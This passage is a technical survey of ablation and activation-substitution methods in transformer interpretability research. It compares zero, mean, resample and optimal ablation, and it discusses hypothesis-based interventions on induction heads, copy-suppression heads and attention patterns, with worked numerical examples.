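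Zero is the most literal value for an absent head, because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and adding zero leaves the stream as it would be if the head did not exist. It is therefore the value to use when testing what the network does with nothing written there. But training adjusted the later layers to a stream that always included the head's output, so zero has no special role in their computations. McGrath and colleagues point out that zero is typically off-distribution, meaning that it creates an internal state that does not occur on ordinary inputs. The exceptions are networks trained with layer dropout or stochastic depth, which switch off whole layers at random.

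In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson explain that such training would teach later layers to treat zero as a sign that the component carries no information, so zero ablation would accurately measure the loss of that information. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study. It also encourages redundancy, because the network has to perform well with random parts missing, and a network that spreads each computation over many components is harder to analyse.

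Even zero ablation can require a decision about what belongs to the component. In Li and Janson's experiments, every prompt begins with the same padding token, so a component's value at that position is the same for every prompt. Heads may attend to this position when no other token is relevant. Li and Janson treat the value there as part of the architecture and leave it unchanged when they zero the component's values at other positions.

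Mean ablation keeps the head's usual offset. The mean is also the constant closest to the component's actual values in squared distance. If the output is linear in the component's value, with a slope statistically independent of that value, the mean also gives the smallest squared error in the output. Li and Janson derive this condition, but add that most networks are highly nonlinear, in which case the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute. Suppose a head writes one vector when the answer is "John" and the opposite vector when it is "Mary". If both answers are equally common, the mean is zero, which the head doesn't write for either answer. Later layers might process it as "no name chosen", or it might push them into a range they never enter on real text.

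A mean can also reveal the input if it is taken over too few prompts. Li and Janson average each token position separately, but IOI prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would include only that prompt and so would identify it. They avoid this by pooling the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

According to McGrath and colleagues, the advantage of resample ablation is that a vector from a real input is more likely to preserve properties of ordinary activations, such as outliers (a few coordinates with unusually large values). Chan and colleagues also prefer it for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter to an explanation. In an appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, they object that zero and mean ablation take the model off-distribution "in an unprincipled manner".

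A resampled vector carries information about the input it came from. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, observe that resample ablation, like mean ablation, deletes only what varies across the reference set. But resample ablation replaces the varying part with a specific alternative, rather than blurring it as the mean does. An accompanying forum post of the same title describes a case where this matters. The language model Pythia 2.8B has to name the sport that a famous athlete plays, and its answer counts as correct if the right sport has the highest logit of the three sports. Mean ablation gives 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Resample ablation gives 0%, because it pushes the model towards a particular wrong sport.

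That 0% also depends on how the experimenters chose the replacements. If they had drawn athletes independently of the prompt, and the three sports were equally common, about a third of the athletes drawn would have played the right sport. A score of zero suggests that the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. That choice depends on the input, so it is closer to counterfactual ablation than to a random draw.

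### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate two ways a substituted value can damage performance. The first is deletion, in which the new value lacks information about the input that the component's own value contained and later layers needed. The second is spoofing, in which the new value inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one. It can also contradict the information in the remaining components, so that the network processes the input in a way it never processed any training example.

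In IOI, for example, an experimenter might replace the output of an S-inhibition head on "Mary and John … Mary" with its output on "Mary and John … John". If later heads depend on this head alone, they may suppress "John", and the model may output "Mary", as it would for the other prompt. If a second S-inhibition head still signals that "Mary" is the repeated name, the signals conflict, and the name movers might attend to neither name. In both cases the model does worse than it would if it had no information about which name was repeated.

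How much worse depends on the loss, and a small classifier from Li and Janson is an extreme case. It has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, the best it could do is give each label a probability of 0.5. If the loss is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the loss would then be $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation would do this on half of its draws, so its average loss would also be infinite.

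Whether an inserted value deletes or spoofs is a separate question from whether it creates an off-distribution state. In the classifier, the inserted value spoofs even though it creates an ordinary state, the one that belongs to the other input. Conversely, a value that the component never takes does no harm if later layers process it just as they would the original.

### Total and optimal ablation

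To measure the effect of deleting a component, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without it. They call a method a total ablation if the substituted value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, the mean over a fixed dataset, and an independent random draw all meet this condition. If the substituted value can depend on the input, the method is a partial ablation.

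Let $Y(x)$ be the intact model's output on input $x$ and $Y(x, a)$ its output when the component has the value $a$. Let $L$ be a loss that compares the two outputs and is zero when they agree. The average damage from a constant $a$ over the inputs $X$ of the task is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,L\big(Y(X, a),\, Y(X)\big).$$

Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that makes $g$ as small as possible. Li and Janson prove that no other total ablation does less damage, even if it draws its values at random:

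1. Take any total ablation and let $A$ be the value it writes in. Its average damage is $\mathbb{E}_{X,A}\,L(Y(X, A), Y(X))$.
2. Split this into two averages, the inner one over inputs for a fixed value $A = a$ and the outer one over the possible values of $A$.
3. Since $A$ is independent of the input, fixing $A = a$ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The inner average is therefore $g(a)$.
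4. The total damage is the average of these numbers, $\mathbb{E}_A\,g(A)$. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value, so $g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A\,g(A)$.

The third step fails for a partial ablation. If the substituted value depends on the input, some values occur more often with inputs on which they do little damage, and the average damage can fall below $g(a^*)$. For example, substituting the component's own value on every input does no damage.

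All total ablations remove all the information that the component carries about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ comes from spoofing. But $g(a^*)$ may itself include some spoofing. If every possible value of the component strongly indicates a particular input, no constant can represent the absence of information. So $g(a^*)$ is best understood as an upper limit on the damage from deletion. An imperfect search for $a^*$ would also make the estimate too high.

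### A component that is 1 or 3

To see how the methods differ, suppose a component has the value 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. The network outputs the square of this value, so the correct output is 1 or 9. The loss is the squared error.

| Ablation | Substituted value | Output | Loss when the correct output is 1 | Loss when the correct output is 9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
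| Optimal | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 0 or 64 | 64 or 0 | 32 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 41 |

For any constant $a$, the average loss is

$$g(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a^2 - 1)^2 + (a^2 - 9)^2\right] = 16 + (a^2 - 5)^2.$$

The 16 is the variance of the correct output, which is the error due to not knowing whether the component is 1 or 3. The second term is the error added by substituting a constant that doesn't produce the best guess, 5. It is 1 for the mean and 25 for zero. The mean gives a slightly low output because the output is not linear in the component. The square of the average is 4, while the average of the squares is 5.

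If the output depends only on the component and some constant produces the average output, resampling gives exactly twice the squared-error loss of the best constant. Half of the resampling loss comes from the missing information and half from variation in the inserted values. The two methods would give the same ranking of such components, so a large spoofing effect doesn't always distort a comparison.

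Zero ablation can badly distort a component's measured importance. If a second component in a similar network has the value 3 on every input, it carries no information, and optimal, mean and resample ablation all give a loss of 0. Zero ablation gives a loss of 81, which makes this component look about twice as important as the one that distinguishes between inputs.

If the experimenter in this example instead averages two random draws and writes in the result, the value is 2 half the time and 1 or 3 a quarter of the time each. The average loss is 24.5, between 32 for one draw and 17 for the full mean. Miller and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in language models, where a mean over a few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only destroys the information.

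### Objections to the optimal constant

The optimal constant may itself be off-distribution, as in the example, where the component never takes the value $\sqrt{5}$. Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention on an internal component has this problem. The other neurons in a layer usually determine the value of any one neuron almost exactly, so changing that neuron alone, even to a resampled value, produces a combination that practically never occurs.

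Li and Janson also restrict the constants they fit. For an attention head, they replace the weighted sum of value vectors, $r_i$, rather than the projected output, $h_i$. The constant can therefore change the residual stream only in directions the head can write to.

A low loss still doesn't show that the network reaches its answer in the usual way. Li and Janson acknowledge that when they use optimal ablation to find circuits, the fitted constants may activate mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But networks evidently do keep some spare mechanisms, which weakens this argument. The IOI circuit has backup name movers, and when McGrath and colleagues ablated a middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, changes in later layers undid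 about 70% of the drop in the top token's logit.

Such compensation may make the smallest damage a poor measure of importance. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy network in which a component normally copies the input $u$ and so produces the whole output. If the component's value differs from $u$, a backup adds $u$ to that value. Setting the component to 0 therefore leaves the output at $u$, and the measured damage is zero.

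Suppose that $u$ is 1 or 3 with equal chance and the loss is again the squared error. Substituting the mean, 2, gives an output of $u + 2$ and a loss of 4. Resampling gives an average loss of 2.5, because half the draws match $u$ and cause no error. Zero is now the optimal constant, and substituting it assigns no importance to a component that normally produces the entire output.

This is the right result for the question Li and Janson ask, since the model can perform perfectly without the component. A researcher who wants to know which component normally produces the answer needs a different measure, such as each component's direct contribution to the logits in the intact run. Li and Janson accept that there may be no rigorous way to prove one definition of importance correct, and they support theirs partly by its usefulness in applications such as finding circuits.

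The constant also depends on the task and the loss. If the component in the example were 3 on nine out of ten inputs, the best constant would rise from 2.24 to 2.86 and the smallest loss would fall from 16 to 5.76. The component would look much less important, even though the network would be the same. Like the mean, the fitted constant can preserve whatever all the task's inputs share, so optimal ablation on IOI prompts may not reveal which components establish that the next word should be a name.

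Changing the loss can remove the difference between some methods. With absolute instead of squared error, every constant from 1 to 3 gives the smallest average loss, 4, while zero gives 5. Resampling also averages 4, because half of the random draws match the input and give no loss, and the other half come from the wrong input and give a loss of 8. A claim about the size of a spoofing effect is therefore incomplete without the loss function.

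Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's own predictions, not the correct labels, because they want to explain the model as it is, including its errors. Suppose a model computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes individual predictions without making them better or worse on average. The component that adds the noise has some importance when measured against the model's own predictions, but none when measured against the labels. Using the model's predictions also ensures that ablation can never improve the score.

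Replacing many components with constants at once creates another problem. A commenter on the forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that, in a large network, one can select zero- or mean-ablated components whose errors cancel out, so the result may look right even though those components matter. The commenter recommends randomness in the ablation, which makes such cancellation harder to arrange. The warning seems to apply to optimal ablation too, because fitting many constants together gives the optimiser more ways to cancel errors. This is a reason to keep some form of random ablation as a check, even if a constant better models the removal of one component.

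### Contrast prompts as a form of removal

Counterfactual ablation removes only some of the information a component carries, because the experimenter builds the contrast prompt from the clean prompt. If both prompts are about a store and an apple, the substituted value still contains information about the store and the apple. Li and Janson consider this a weakness when the method is used to measure the effect of removing a component, because the remaining information may help the model with the task, and the damage may then be smaller than it would be without the component.

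The leak is an advantage for a researcher with a narrower question, because keeping the store and the apple the same means that any change in the output comes from the names. Li and Janson agree that the shared tokens reduce conflicts between the substituted value and the rest of the network, and think this is the main reason the method is popular. They suggest that, where a good contrast exists, counterfactual ablation may have been the best measure of deletion before their own.

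This method can still spoof, because a contrast prompt with a different right answer pushes the model towards that answer, as resampling did with the sports. A neutral contrast prompt, such as one with unrelated names, doesn't push the model towards the wrong name in the clean prompt. But finding a neutral prompt takes judgement, and some tasks may not have one. The method also works best when the two prompts share nearly all their tokens, which is hard to arrange for general behaviour in free text.

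Optimal ablation estimates how much a model's performance drops when a component no longer carries any information about the task's inputs. Counterfactual ablation measures the drop from changing one chosen property of the input. The substituted value still leaks information about the original input, which keeps the other properties fixed.

### Whether the question fixes the ablation

A commenter on the forum post by Miller and colleagues argued that if different questions require different values, a sufficiently precise question might determine the value completely. Miller and colleagues had written that there is often no clearly correct method, for example when choosing between mean and resample ablation, and that the ablation determines the task. They recommended zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation to find only the mechanism that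 picks the right name once the context calls for one.

The commenter replied that once the question is clear, there is a correct ablation. In the commenter's view, researchers should use zero to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, average over a distribution of inputs to study typical behaviour, and use "pessimal" ablation, which presumably means the most damaging value, to study the worst case. One of the post's authors agreed and said this was what they had meant by the ablation determining the task.

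The two disagreed about the mean. The commenter asked whether anyone would want it except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The author answered that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just replace activations, and that the mean has the advantage of not biasing the model towards a particular wrong output. But the commenter had in mind a more compute-intensive procedure, which runs the network with many different draws and averages the outputs. The commenter saw both the mean and a single draw as approximations to this average that take less compute.

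In the example with 1 and 3, averaging the two resampled outputs, 1 and 9, gives 5. Scoring this average against the correct output gives a loss of 16, the same as optimal ablation. Scoring each draw separately and averaging the losses gives 32. Both procedures draw the same values from the same distribution, so even "resample ablation over this dataset" doesn't determine the loss unless the experimenter also specifies whether to average before or after scoring.

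In another comment in the forum discussion, a reader disputed the recommendation of zero. The reader argued that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero for finding the mechanism that decides to output a name, because most web text doesn't call for a name next. "Mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is given. The author accepted the correction. The web-text mean may even work better than zero, because it keeps the component's general offset, which zero removes.

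Reproducing a behaviour from scratch doesn't clearly require zero ablation either. An engineer who rebuilds the network without a head could easily add a constant vector to the stream. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods, which remove parts of a network to make it smaller, do something similar. When a block's scale reaches zero, a constant remains, and training adjusts it to minimise the loss. Optimal ablation is right if the rebuilt network may contain such constants, and zero ablation is right if it may contain only the listed components.

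The commenter's thesis is therefore defensible, but only if the question specifies the dataset, the score, the order of averaging, and what may remain in the component's place. A researcher who specifies all this has already made much of the choice between ablations, but readers can then see that choice and disagree with it.

A precise question may also require a value outside the standard list. Li and Janson propose a test for the claim that a component only sorts inputs into a few classes. The experimenter fits several constants instead of one and, for each input, uses whichever gives the smallest loss. In the example, the constants 1 and 3 reduce the loss from 16 to 0, so the component provides only a choice between two classes. This ablation is partial, because the choice of constant depends on the input. It removes everything except the information that the component provides under the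 hypothesis.

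## Experiments with values built from a hypothesis about the head

Li and Janson's test with several constants is based on a modest hypothesis, that a component only sorts inputs into a few classes. Other researchers have based their substituted values on more specific hypotheses, such as which token a head should attend to or which logit it should lower.

A researcher can write a hypothesis about an attention head into its attention pattern, value vectors, or output. The pattern is the easiest to set by hand because each weight refers to a readable token. The meaning of a value vector or an output depends on the directions that the particular network learned to use. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* when they trained small networks with a first layer copied from a trained one. A new network learned much faster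 if the donor had started from the same random weights, even though donors with different starting weights had learned the same kind of algorithm. Singh and colleagues therefore set attention patterns and other activations instead of copying weights.

### Induction on a five-token sequence

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text and "A" occurs again, they raise the logit of "B". In the standard account, a previous token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head in the second layer then compares the current token with these records, attends to the position whose record matches, and copies the token there.

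Singh and colleagues use the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", in which letters stand for images and digits for their labels. The right continuation is "0", so an induction head should attend from the fifth token to the second. Suppose that a head adds to each label's logit 4 times its attention weight on that label, and that the rest of the network favours "1" by 1. The head's weights on the five tokens are 0.05, 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0. The logit difference, "0" minus "1", is then $4(0.80 - 0.10) - 1 = 1.8$. Different interventions on the head give these results:

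| Intervention | Weight on "0" | Weight on "1" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| zero the output | | | −1 |
| attend only to the token after the earlier "A" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| attend only to the previous token | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| attend equally to all five tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1 |
| block attention to "0" and rescale the other weights | 0 | 0.50 | −3 |

Zeroing the head's output shows that the head contributes 2.8, enough to decide the answer. Any head that favoured "0" by 2.8 would give the same result, however it worked. The hand-set induction pattern replaces only the attention weights and keeps the value vectors. The network still gives the right answer, so attending to the token after the earlier "A" is sufficient for the head's part in the task. Substituting the previous-token pattern tests a rival hypothesis about the head, and the network then gives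 the wrong answer.

The hand-set induction pattern produces a larger logit difference than the head itself, 3 instead of 1.8, so a score based on performance can exceed 100%. If "0" and "1" are the only possible answers, the loss (minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability) is 0.15 for the intact network, 1.31 with the head's output zeroed, and 0.05 with the hand-set pattern. The pattern therefore recovers $(1.31 - 0.05)/(1.31 - 0.15)$, or 109%, of the loss that zeroing adds. The KL divergence from the intact network's output is 0.066 with the hand-set pattern and 0.763 with the head's output zeroed, so by this measure the pattern explains $1 - 0.066/0.763$, or 91%, of the head's effect. KL divergence is better for testing a description of the head, because it also penalises an idealised pattern for doing the task better than the head does.

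Either score applies only to the sequences tested. Suppose the last token is "a", which is similar but not identical to "A", and the head gives "0" a weight of 0.5 and "1" a weight of 0.1. The head then contributes 1.6 to the logit difference. A hand-set rule for exact repeats would contribute nothing, an error that a researcher who tests only exact repeats would miss.

### Idealised patterns in trained networks

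In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a gap in two-layer transformers without MLPs. For each head, they replaced the attention scores with an idealised version and compared the rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head.

For a previous token head, a rule that attends only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. Induction heads tend to attend to the first token of the text when nothing matches, so the rule for an induction head attended to that token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65%. The induction heads tested also matched pairs of consecutive tokens, and adding this to the rule recovered another 10%.

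The same method showed that one description was almost complete and that another, even after a revision, left about a quarter of its head's effect unexplained. Zeroing the two heads would have shown that both matter, but not how complete each description was.

### Freezing the pattern

A researcher can also take the pattern from the network itself and hold it fixed while changing something else. The substituted pattern is then correct for the prompt, and the researcher uses the hypothesis to choose what to hold fixed.

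Elhage and colleagues froze patterns to simplify the mathematics of a transformer without MLPs. With fixed weights $A_{ij}$, a head's output is linear in the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the logits are then a sum of terms, one for each path from the token embeddings through the heads to the output. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much a two-layer model relies on paths in which a second head copies what a first head has written. They separated the paths as follows:

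1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but write zeros into the residual stream. The loss now depends only on the direct path from embeddings to logits.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and have each head write the output saved in step 2. Those outputs depend only on the embeddings, so this run adds the paths through one head.
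4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which adds the paths through two heads.

The change in loss from one run to the next measures how much each set of paths adds. In the model studied, the paths through two heads added little. The procedure supplies the correct attention patterns in every run, so this result doesn't include the first layer's effect on the second layer's attention patterns, which could still be large.

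Pattern-preserving ablation uses the same idea to study particular heads. Singh and colleagues credit the method to Olsson and colleagues (2022) and implement it in two runs. They first run the network without changes and save the attention patterns. In the second run, they set the outputs of the ablated heads to zero, write the saved patterns into the later heads, and let the network compute everything else. The measured effect includes what the ablated heads contribute to the output directly and through the value vectors of later heads, but not their influence on where later heads attend, which ordinary zero ablation would include.

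Singh and colleagues applied this to transformers with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, trained on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A" with five possible labels. The intact network was 99.99% accurate. If first-layer heads only determine where the second layer attends, as the standard account of induction implies, then zeroing all eight while preserving the second layer's attention patterns should not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55%, little better than guessing between the two labels in the sequence.

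They also tried the reverse, preserving the second layer's value vectors and letting its patterns change, which reduced accuracy to 11%. Preserving both the patterns and the value vectors gave 99.98%, so the first layer contributes almost nothing to the answer directly. It helps the second layer both find the right label and copy it.

To see which heads do which, they separated the three previous token heads, identified from their attention patterns, from the other five:

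| First-layer heads set to zero | Accuracy with second-layer patterns preserved | Accuracy with second-layer value vectors preserved |
|---|---|---|
| the three previous token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| the other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous token heads work almost entirely by directing attention, while the other five supply information for the second layer to copy. Singh and colleagues still wrote zeros into the ablated heads, so the low accuracies may be partly due to removing an offset that later value vectors depend on. The high accuracies are more reliable evidence, because any such effect must be small where accuracy stays above 99%.

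### Clamping heads during training

In separate experiments, Singh and colleagues held parts of the circuit at prescribed values throughout training, which they call clamping. They wanted to explain why induction appears suddenly in ordinary training, where accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps. If the delay occurs because several parts are useful only in combination, clamping all but one of them should make learning smooth.

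| What the experimenters prescribed | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| nothing | abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| one first-layer head always attends to the previous token | abruptly, much as before |
| the first layer passes on the previous token perfectly | abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| a second-layer head attends only to the correct label | smoothly |
| a second-layer head copies perfectly whatever label it attends to | abruptly, over about 50,000 iterations, after a short plateau |
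| the first layer is perfect and the second copies perfectly | closer to smoothly |

Singh and colleagues could not simulate a perfect first layer just by setting an attention pattern by hand, so they changed the tokens used to compute the second layer's attention. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", they computed that attention as if the input were "A A 0 B A", in which positions two to four hold the token before them. The last "A" can then match the second position. They computed the value vectors from the original sequence, so the second position still supplied "0". This makes the task slightly easier than in a real network, where information about the current and previous tokens shares one residual stream.

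Singh and colleagues conclude that learning depends on three interacting parts, which are passing on the previous token, matching it, and copying the label. They did not need to show that a head already computed the prescribed pattern, because they were studying what the rest of the network still had to learn. The results were less clear when they wrote the same perfect patterns into saved checkpoints of an ordinary training run. The loss fell abruptly for both a perfect previous-token pattern and a perfect match, so the difference between the two was not visible.

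Clamping also slowed learning severely when they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. They suspect that some of these heads normally help the second layer to copy. They did not test this, but it would agree with the ablation results above. If they are right, forcing all eight heads into a pattern that suited three of them destroyed the function of the other five.

### Keeping one function of a head

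*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested a hypothesis about a head's whole output. It claimed that the main role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover from the IOI circuit, on ordinary text is to suppress copying. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

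Their ablation keeps this function and removes everything else that the head contributes directly to the logits. It has three steps:

1. Split the head's output at position $i$ into the contributions $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ from each earlier token $j$.
2. Using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits before the last layer, find the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at this point. Replace the vectors $W_O v_j$ of all other tokens with their mean.
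3. Project each remaining vector onto the direction that raises the logit of its own token $j$, and keep the result only if it is negative.

If $u_j$ is the unit vector in that direction, each remaining token contributes

$$A_{ij}\,\min(0,\; u_j^\top W_O v_j)\,u_j.$$

McDougall and colleagues scored the ablation by $1 - D_{\text{keep}}/D_{\text{mean}}$, where $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model under their ablation and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when they mean-ablate the head's direct effect. On a large sample of web text, the full ablation scored 76.9%, step 2 alone 95.2%, and step 3 alone 81.1%. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the full ablation scored 88.1%.

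The result again depends on the metric. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average change, and the head raises the loss on nearly as many tokens as it lowers it. The score also depends on the baseline. If mean ablation had caused twice as much divergence, the same ablation would have scored about 88%.

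The substituted value also uses the head's own attention weights $A_{ij}$, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. The ablation therefore tests what the head does to a token it attends to, but only loosely tests why it attends there. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses copying.

In a stricter test, they recomputed the attention paid to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token. Even with the head's outputs unchanged, this recovered only 25% of its effect. Recovery rose to 61% when they included closely related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. They evaluated on text not used for the fitting, but a rule with that many fitted numbers is a weaker explanation than the original rule.

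A correct hypothesis can still get a low score. After the improvements, 57 of 6,000 predictions still differed substantially from the intact model's. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head was still suppressing copies in these cases, but their procedure failed to recognise them.

### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Attention knockout tests a narrower claim, that the network needs to move information from one token to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how models complete statements of fact. To test whether the last position in "The Colosseum is in" needs information from "Colosseum", an experimenter sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity. The corresponding weight becomes zero, and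 the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. The value vectors don't change.

If blocking the connection makes the right answer much less likely, the connection is necessary at the blocked layers. A small effect is harder to interpret because, as Geva and colleagues point out, the information may already have moved between the positions in earlier layers.

Redistributing attention can also exaggerate a connection's importance. In the induction example, blocking "0" increases the weight on "1" from 0.10 to 0.50, and the logit difference falls to −3. This is lower than the −1 from removing the head entirely, because the head now pushes the output toward the wrong answer. This is spoofing, even though the experimenter meant only to delete a connection. The effect would be milder if most of the freed attention went to a token whose value vector has little influence.

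Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use knockout to test a hypothesis about individual heads. They block an induction head's attention to tokens that previously followed similar ones, which should disable the induction pattern but preserve the head's other functions. They then compare the damage with that from removing the head completely. Similar damage would suggest that the head mainly does induction, provided that the attention shifted to other tokens doesn't do much damage itself.

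Crosbie and Shutova found that completely ablating a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing. This result alone shows that the heads are necessary for the tasks, but not which of their functions are necessary.

### Replacements from equivalent inputs

Causal scrubbing, the method of Chan and colleagues, draws each substituted value at random from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, so it avoids idealised values.

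Suppose the hypothesis is that the induction head's output depends only on which label followed the earlier copy of the last token. The sequences "A 0 B 1 A" and "C 1 D 0 D" are then equivalent because that label is "0" in both, so swapping the head's outputs between them should make no difference. If the head contributed 2.8 when the match was in the first pair but only 2.0 when it was in the second, some swaps would lower the logit difference from 1.8 to 1.0. This would show that the head's output also depends on the match's position. Ordinary resample ablation would also draw sequences with the answer "1", so the drop in the logit difference would mix the effect of losing the label with the effect of losing everything else.

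The full procedure repeats this for the inputs to each component. For example, the key vector at the second position can come from any sequence in which "A" precedes that position, and the value vector from any sequence in which the second token is "0". Parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant take their values from unrelated inputs. The score is usually the share of the performance lost under complete randomisation that the scrubbed model recovers:

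$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

A high score supports the claim that the differences within each group don't matter to the task. But a hypothesis that puts every input in its own group would always score 100%, because each value would replace itself. The score is therefore informative only when considered alongside how much the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

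In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to the paths between components. They remove the contribution of every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis and measure how closely the result resembles the original network. When the two differ, they trace the discrepancy to particular paths and revise the hypothesis. They use this method to refine several claims about induction heads in a transformer without MLPs.

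Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), test a more exact prediction. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task and matches its variables to components of the network. For induction, the causal model might have a single intermediate variable, the label that followed the earlier copy, which determines the answer. The researcher then runs the causal model on a base input with that variable set to the value it takes on a source input, and does the same with the matching component in the network. The test succeeds if the causal model and the network give the same answer.

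With "A 0 B 1 B" as the base and "A 0 B 1 A" as the source, the causal model predicts that patching will change the answer from "1" to "0". If the head treats both labels alike, the network's logit difference on the base is $4(0.10 - 0.80) - 1 = -3.8$, which gives "1". Patching in the head's output from the source raises the difference to 1.8, which gives "0" as predicted. Zeroing the head would change the difference to −1 but leave the answer at "1", so it wouldn't test the prediction.

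This experiment substitutes the same value as counterfactual ablation, but the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, and the researcher records how often the network produces it over many pairs of inputs. Later versions of the method also learn which directions in a component's activation space to exchange, which gives the researcher more freedom to find a match between the hypothesis and the network.

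### Whether the value assumes the answer

The main objection to these experiments is that they are circular. An experimenter who writes in the predicted pattern cannot learn from that run whether the head would have produced it. Suppose the head in the induction example attended equally to all five tokens. The network would wrongly answer "1", with a logit difference of −1. Setting the induction pattern by hand would raise the difference to 3 and correct the answer, even though the head never does induction. This would show that the head's value vectors and the rest of the network can use such a pattern, but a researcher who looked only at performance would mistake it for evidence that the head does induction.

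Comparing the output with the intact network's, as McDougall and colleagues did, would expose this error. But matching outputs don't prove that the attention patterns match. Jain and Wallace (2019), as described in Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), found that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions. A claim about how a head attends therefore also requires comparing the patterns directly.

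McDougall and colleagues made such a comparison on the predictions where head 10.7 was most useful. When they reduced the information at the attended tokens to the tokens' own identities, the head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With a somewhat richer representation of each token, the median drop was 0.06. Their simplified account of the attention was incomplete, even though the test of the head's output had scored well.

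The other part of the objection is that a hypothesis-based value can miss functions the researcher hasn't thought of. In a 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter language model, some heads that copy repeated random tokens also match words with their translations in another language. An exact-match pattern would remove the translation matching, and an experiment on random tokens wouldn't reveal the loss. Similarly, head 10.7 suppresses many kinds of token besides names, but a value that encoded only the suppression of names could have passed a test on IOI.

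Several results above show that such tests can count against a hypothesis as well as confirm it. If first-layer heads only directed attention, accuracy should have been near 100%, but Singh and colleagues measured 55%. Exact matching explained about 65% of an induction head's effect, and the simplest account of head 10.7's attention explained 25%. In each case the hypothesis determined what the experimenter substituted or preserved, but not how the network responded. Any score below 100% also shows that the hypothesis is incomplete, although it doesn't identify what is missing.

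Rival hypotheses and other heads can serve as controls. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the ablation that was harmless for one group of first-layer heads was damaging for the other. The control for copy suppression separated the heads less clearly. McDougall and colleagues applied their ablation to every head in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but many others scored above 50%, so not all of that score is evidence for a function peculiar to 10.7, and its margin over the other heads is better evidence than the score itself.

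Researchers can also discover a function by one method and test its description by another. McDougall and colleagues began with mean ablation, which required no theory of the head. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect and found that 80% of the sample fitted their criteria for copy suppression. They then examined the weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token alone would place it among the ten that the head suppresses most. They built the ablation that keeps copy suppression and removes the rest only after the hypothesis had this independent support, and used it to test whether copy suppression was sufficient to reproduce the head's effect.

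The circularity objection therefore rules out treating good performance under a hand-set value as proof of what a head does. The objection is much weaker when the hypothesis comes from other evidence, the comparison is with the head's own behaviour, and rival values fail the same test.

### Current use

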